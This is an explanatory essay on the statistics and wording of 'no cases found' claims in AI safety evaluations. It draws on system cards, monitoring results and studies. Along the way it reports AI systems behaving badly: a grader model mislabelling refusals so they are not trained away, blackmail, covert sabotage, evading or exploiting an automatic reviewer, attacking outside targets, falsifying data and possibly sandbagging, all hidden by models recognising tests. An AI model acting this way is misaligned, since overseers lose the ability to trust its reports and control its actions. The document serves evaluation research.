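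An automated auditor that shares its target's objections may see a failure and not report it. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed them. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. The transcripts all involved values that Claude models tend to defend, and judges from other companies made far fewer such errors. Using graders from several companies, and having people check some of the unflagged transcripts, would reduce the risk of unreported failures.

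### Why more trials do not cure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters when it changes the model's behavior, and there is direct evidence that this happens. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Suppression may have had other effects, and 7% is still far below Opus 4's 96%. But the result undermines the claim that Sonnet 4.5 scored zero simply because it had no disposition to blackmail.

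Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no strategic deception in an early version of Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12% in other models. It could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware it was being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that one method of training against scheming reduced it substantially, but that part of the improvement reflected models' awareness of being tested.

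Awareness of being tested does not always improve behavior. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Anthropic also suggests that earlier models may have recognized fictional scenarios and played along. If so, the 96% may partly reflect how Opus 4 behaved when it thought it was in a story.

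Suppose a model never shows the behavior when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share *r* of the trials. Only the remaining (1 − *r*)*n* trials are informative, so after *n* trials with no cases the upper bound on the rate when the model does not suspect a test is about

3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*]

| Share of 1,000 trials recognized | Informative trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
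| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | none |

If the model recognizes every trial as a test, more trials will only measure more precisely how it behaves when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes most of them, more trials help only if the tester knows *r*. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test gives only a minimum for the number it recognized, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The unrecognized trials may also be the least serious ones. Where high stakes lead the model to recognize the test, as in the UK study, the most serious situations may provide no informative trials.

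A behavior that occurs only under certain conditions causes the same difficulty, even if the model does not detect tests. If a model makes false promises only to customers who write in Welsh, no number of English test messages will reveal this behavior. The tester has to include Welsh messages, either by thinking of the condition or by sampling messages from customers who write in Welsh.

Testers therefore need different trials or different evidence to make progress. They can make scenarios more realistic, or replay real conversations, which GPT-5.2 rarely identified as tests. They can suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and see whether its behavior changes, as in the blackmail experiment. They can also keep some scenarios out of training and publication, so that a later score of zero doesn't just reflect practice. None of these methods can test a condition that nobody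 has thought of and that hasn't yet occurred in real use.

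## How to word a claim of absence

When a test finds no cases, the tester still has to write a sentence that someone else will rely on. This template covers what the reader of that sentence needs:

*In [number] independent situations drawn from [population], with [number] samples of each, [grader and its sensitivity] found [number] cases of [behavior], so the rate in [population] is below [bound] at [level] confidence, assuming [main untested assumption].*

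Suppose the refund company draws 400 customer messages at random from June's and runs the model once on each. The grader, which caught 45 of 50 planted false promises, flags nothing. With the 5% error split equally between the grader and the trials, the grader's sensitivity is at least 0.78 and the rate of flagged cases at most 0.92%, so the bound is 0.92%/0.78, or about 1.2%. The company can write:

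*In 400 customer messages drawn at random from June's, with one reply to each, a model grader that caught 45 of 50 planted false promises found none, so the rate of false promises in such messages is below 1.2% at 95% confidence, assuming that real false promises are as easy to catch as planted ones.*

At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 such messages would produce about 120 false promises, and 10 million would produce about 120,000. These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower. But with a uniform prior and a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance that the next 10,000 messages would produce none is only about 3.5%. To lower the upper limit to 100 false promises in 10 million messages, the company would need about 470,000 test messages with no false promises found.

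The template lists situations and samples separately because 400 replies could also come from 20 replies to each of 20 messages. The safe bound would then be about 22%.

### Matching the phrase to the evidence

Common phrases for absence need different evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Phrase | Evidence it needs | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We observed no cases" | The number of trials and a check of the grader | "We observed no false promises." | "We observed no false promises in replies to 400 messages. The grader caught 45 of 50 planted ones." |
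| "The rate is below x" | A random sample from a stated population | "The rate of false promises is 0%." | "In messages like June's, the rate is below 1.2% at 95% confidence." |
| "No worse than the previous model" | Trials of both models and a margin set beforehand | "We found no significant increase." | "In 10,000 trials per model, the rate rose by at most 0.34 points at 95% confidence, within our one-point margin." |
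| "We found none despite searching" | A record of the effort and the searchers' success with planted faults | "Extensive red-teaming found no false promises." | "Five people spent 200 hours trying to get a false promise and failed. They had found nine of ten planted faults." |
| "The model does not" | More than trials can provide, so state a rate instead | "The model does not make false promises." | "At 95% confidence, the model makes fewer than 120 false promises per 10,000 messages like June's." |
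| "The model cannot" | A feature of the system that someone has checked | "The model cannot issue refunds." | "The model's account has no permission to issue refunds. An engineer confirmed this on July 3." |

Writers can easily slip from one phrase to a stronger one. In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text. Later in the card, it reports that Astra "is not able to" do so. To support the stronger claim, OpenAI would need a record of how hard it tried to get Astra to hide its reasoning this way, and of whether its detectors would have noticed.

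### How developers and evaluators state zeros

Some reports published in 2026 give a zero without the number of trials. In one case, OpenAI tested whether a model would try to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs, and Astra "made no attempts". About 59 runs without an attempt would show that Astra's rate is below 5%. But Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's set-up in only 0.3% of runs, and ruling out that rate for Astra would take about 1,000 runs with no such exploit. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell which claim the zero supports. OpenAI does say it built the test after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have practiced on it.

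In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute reports that in simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute also found "no instances" of Astra sabotaging safety research, but the card does not give the number of samples beside this finding. The denominator matters even more for a zero than for a positive count, because "no instances" could mean none in ten samples or none in 10,000.

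The hacking results also show why the population matters. Under the stricter instructions the rate was 2 in 500, so a test of 100 samples would have found no attacks about two-thirds of the time. A report that Astra "did not attack outside targets" would then have omitted the 12% rate under slightly vaguer instructions.

Readers can sometimes work out a minimum number of trials from a reported percentage. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Astra legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which is only possible with at least 75 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be at most 3.9%, but they may not have been, since several runs could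 share a problem. OpenAI states the limits of Astra's zero result well, explaining that the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

A zero in a table may also be a rounded number. In OpenAI's results for simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs, and in 0.3% of runs with a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy probably didn't cause the disruptions. A true rate of 0.3% would produce no cases in 300 runs about 41% of the time, and an observed rate of 0.04% would be rounded to 0.0% even though cases had occurred. Writing "0 of 300" instead of "0.0%" makes clear that the zero isn't rounded.

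The zero result closest to the template comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor perfect, the upper bound would be 0.0055%, or about one in 18,000. OpenAI names the population and warns that the results are more informative about internal use than about customer use.

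OpenAI says it validated the monitor on synthetic cases, but it doesn't report what share of cases the monitor catches alongside the count of zero. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The bound could therefore be much too low.

Anthropic's monitoring statements have a similar gap, and their wording also changed between models. In July, the summary of the Opus 5 system card said that monitoring of Anthropic's internal use had found no sandbagging, malicious actions or oversight evasion. In September, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic listed "overtly malicious actions" and "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion". The added qualifiers may only describe the same check more carefully, but a reader can't tell whether the monitor found something in September that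 the July wording would have covered. If the definition of a behavior changes, the developer should say so and, if possible, apply the new definition to the old data.

Apollo Research's contribution to OpenAI's card shows how to report zero cases in a large number of runs without overclaiming. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of the 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the ordinary rate, those 20,000 runs would have included about 34 cases, so the explanation clearly made a difference. But all the runs used one task, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Apollo concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days with the model, which often said that it was being tested.

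The main untested assumption in a claim of absence is often about how evaluation awareness affects the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports high awareness scores in 43% of audit transcripts but does little to estimate how awareness changes the model's behavior.

Small research groups can word a null result just as carefully. *PresenceBench* compared responses based on a correct description of the user's state with responses based on a wrong one, and raters did not reliably prefer either. The paper calls this "a non-detection, not evidence that the correct and mismatched states are equivalent." It also does not call a cheaper set-up more efficient, because the study had not shown that the cheaper set-up's answers were at least as correct.

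Qualifications help only if readers see them. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and six days later added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary from the release date, reports the better alignment results without that warning. News reports shorten the claims further. Greenberg, summarizing a report by the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that no models in its tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but did not say what the tests were or how many were run. Testers should put the population and the bound in the same sentence as the zero, where they are harder to cut.

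### What official guidance covers

Official guidance recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, but most of it concerns what models are able to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals in its *Best Practice* (2026). The document excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and these exclusions cover most of the claims discussed here.

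Some of the network's advice also needs adapting when an evaluation finds no cases. The standard error it recommends would give "0% ± 0", so an upper bound is better. The network also recommends checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of replies, a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about one case, which is far too few to measure a grader's sensitivity, so the evaluator needs planted cases as well. The network's warning about unspoken awareness of a test applies unchanged.

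NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not extend them beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

The Canadian government's advice is easier to apply to a result of zero. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and that evaluators describe the context of use and the extent to which people checked automated grading. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This matches a Wilson interval, which for a score of 0 out of 100 would run from 0% to 3.7%.

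The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. A tester looking for a rare behavior should stop only when the upper bound on the behavior's rate, calculated with a sequential method, is as low as the claim requires, because an estimate of zero can look stable after a handful of trials.

### Whether a bound gives false precision

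A numerical bound can seem more informative than it is when the population is poorly defined. If testers had invented the 400 refund messages, the 1.2% would apply only to messages that such testers write, but many readers would apply it to customers. More trials would make the problem worse, because with 40,000 invented messages the bound would fall to about 0.012% without becoming any more relevant to real use.

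Stating a probability in words avoids a misleading number but makes the claim hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that is still unknown. It supports this with four narrower judgments, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Words are reasonable here because no random sample could give a rate for such a claim. Still, one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, and neither can calculate how the four judgments combine.

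When the evidence is a count of trials, leaving out the bound also hides how strong the test was. "We found no cases" reads the same after 20 trials as after 20,000, although the bound is 13.9% for the smaller test and 0.015% for the larger one. If laboratories published the bound, as Kaur proposes, readers could see which tests were weak.

The objection about precision holds when the population is poorly defined, but the tester should still report how small the test was. The tester can present the bound as a limit on the test: "Even if these 400 messages were typical of real use, the test could not rule out a rate of 1.2%." This gives the reader the number without suggesting that the real rate is below it. The tester should then make any claim about real use in words rather than numbers, and give reasons for it.

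### A count, a bound or a posterior

A plain count, such as 0 of 400, requires no statistical assumptions, and experts can use it for their own calculations. Other readers may take it to mean "never". An upper bound prevents that misreading, but people tend to treat the bound as an estimate of the actual rate. If the refund company budgeted for 120 false promises in 10,000 messages, it would probably set aside too much. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the posterior mean is about 28 false promises under a uniform prior and 14 under the Jeffreys prior.

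The full posterior is best for readers who have to weigh the consequences of a decision or combine the result with other evidence, as Winkler and colleagues argued. But when a test finds no cases, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and few readers of a system card could judge whether the prior was sensible. A public statement should therefore normally give the count and the bound. The developer can publish the data and the posterior under two or three stated priors for readers who need to make decisions. Every version should include the count, because nobody can recover the count or the number of situations from a posterior alone.

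### When to give no rate

A tester shouldn't give a rate for a behavior if the grader might miss nearly every case. Transformer, a publication on AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Because the grader's sensitivity may be close to zero, no number of clean tests would support a rate for covert underperformance.

A tester can't give a rate for ordinary use if the search adapted to the model's answers or if the model recognized every trial as a test. A tester also can't give a rate for a condition that no trial included. The usual bound on the rate is invalid if the tester picked out the zero result after looking at many results or did not record the number of trials.

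In these cases the tester can still report what they did. Anthropic called one result for Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. A failed search for sabotage could be reported similarly: "Our auditor held 300 conversations designed to provoke sabotage, and we confirmed no cases of it. We have not measured how often the auditor detects sabotage, so we do not report how often it occurs."
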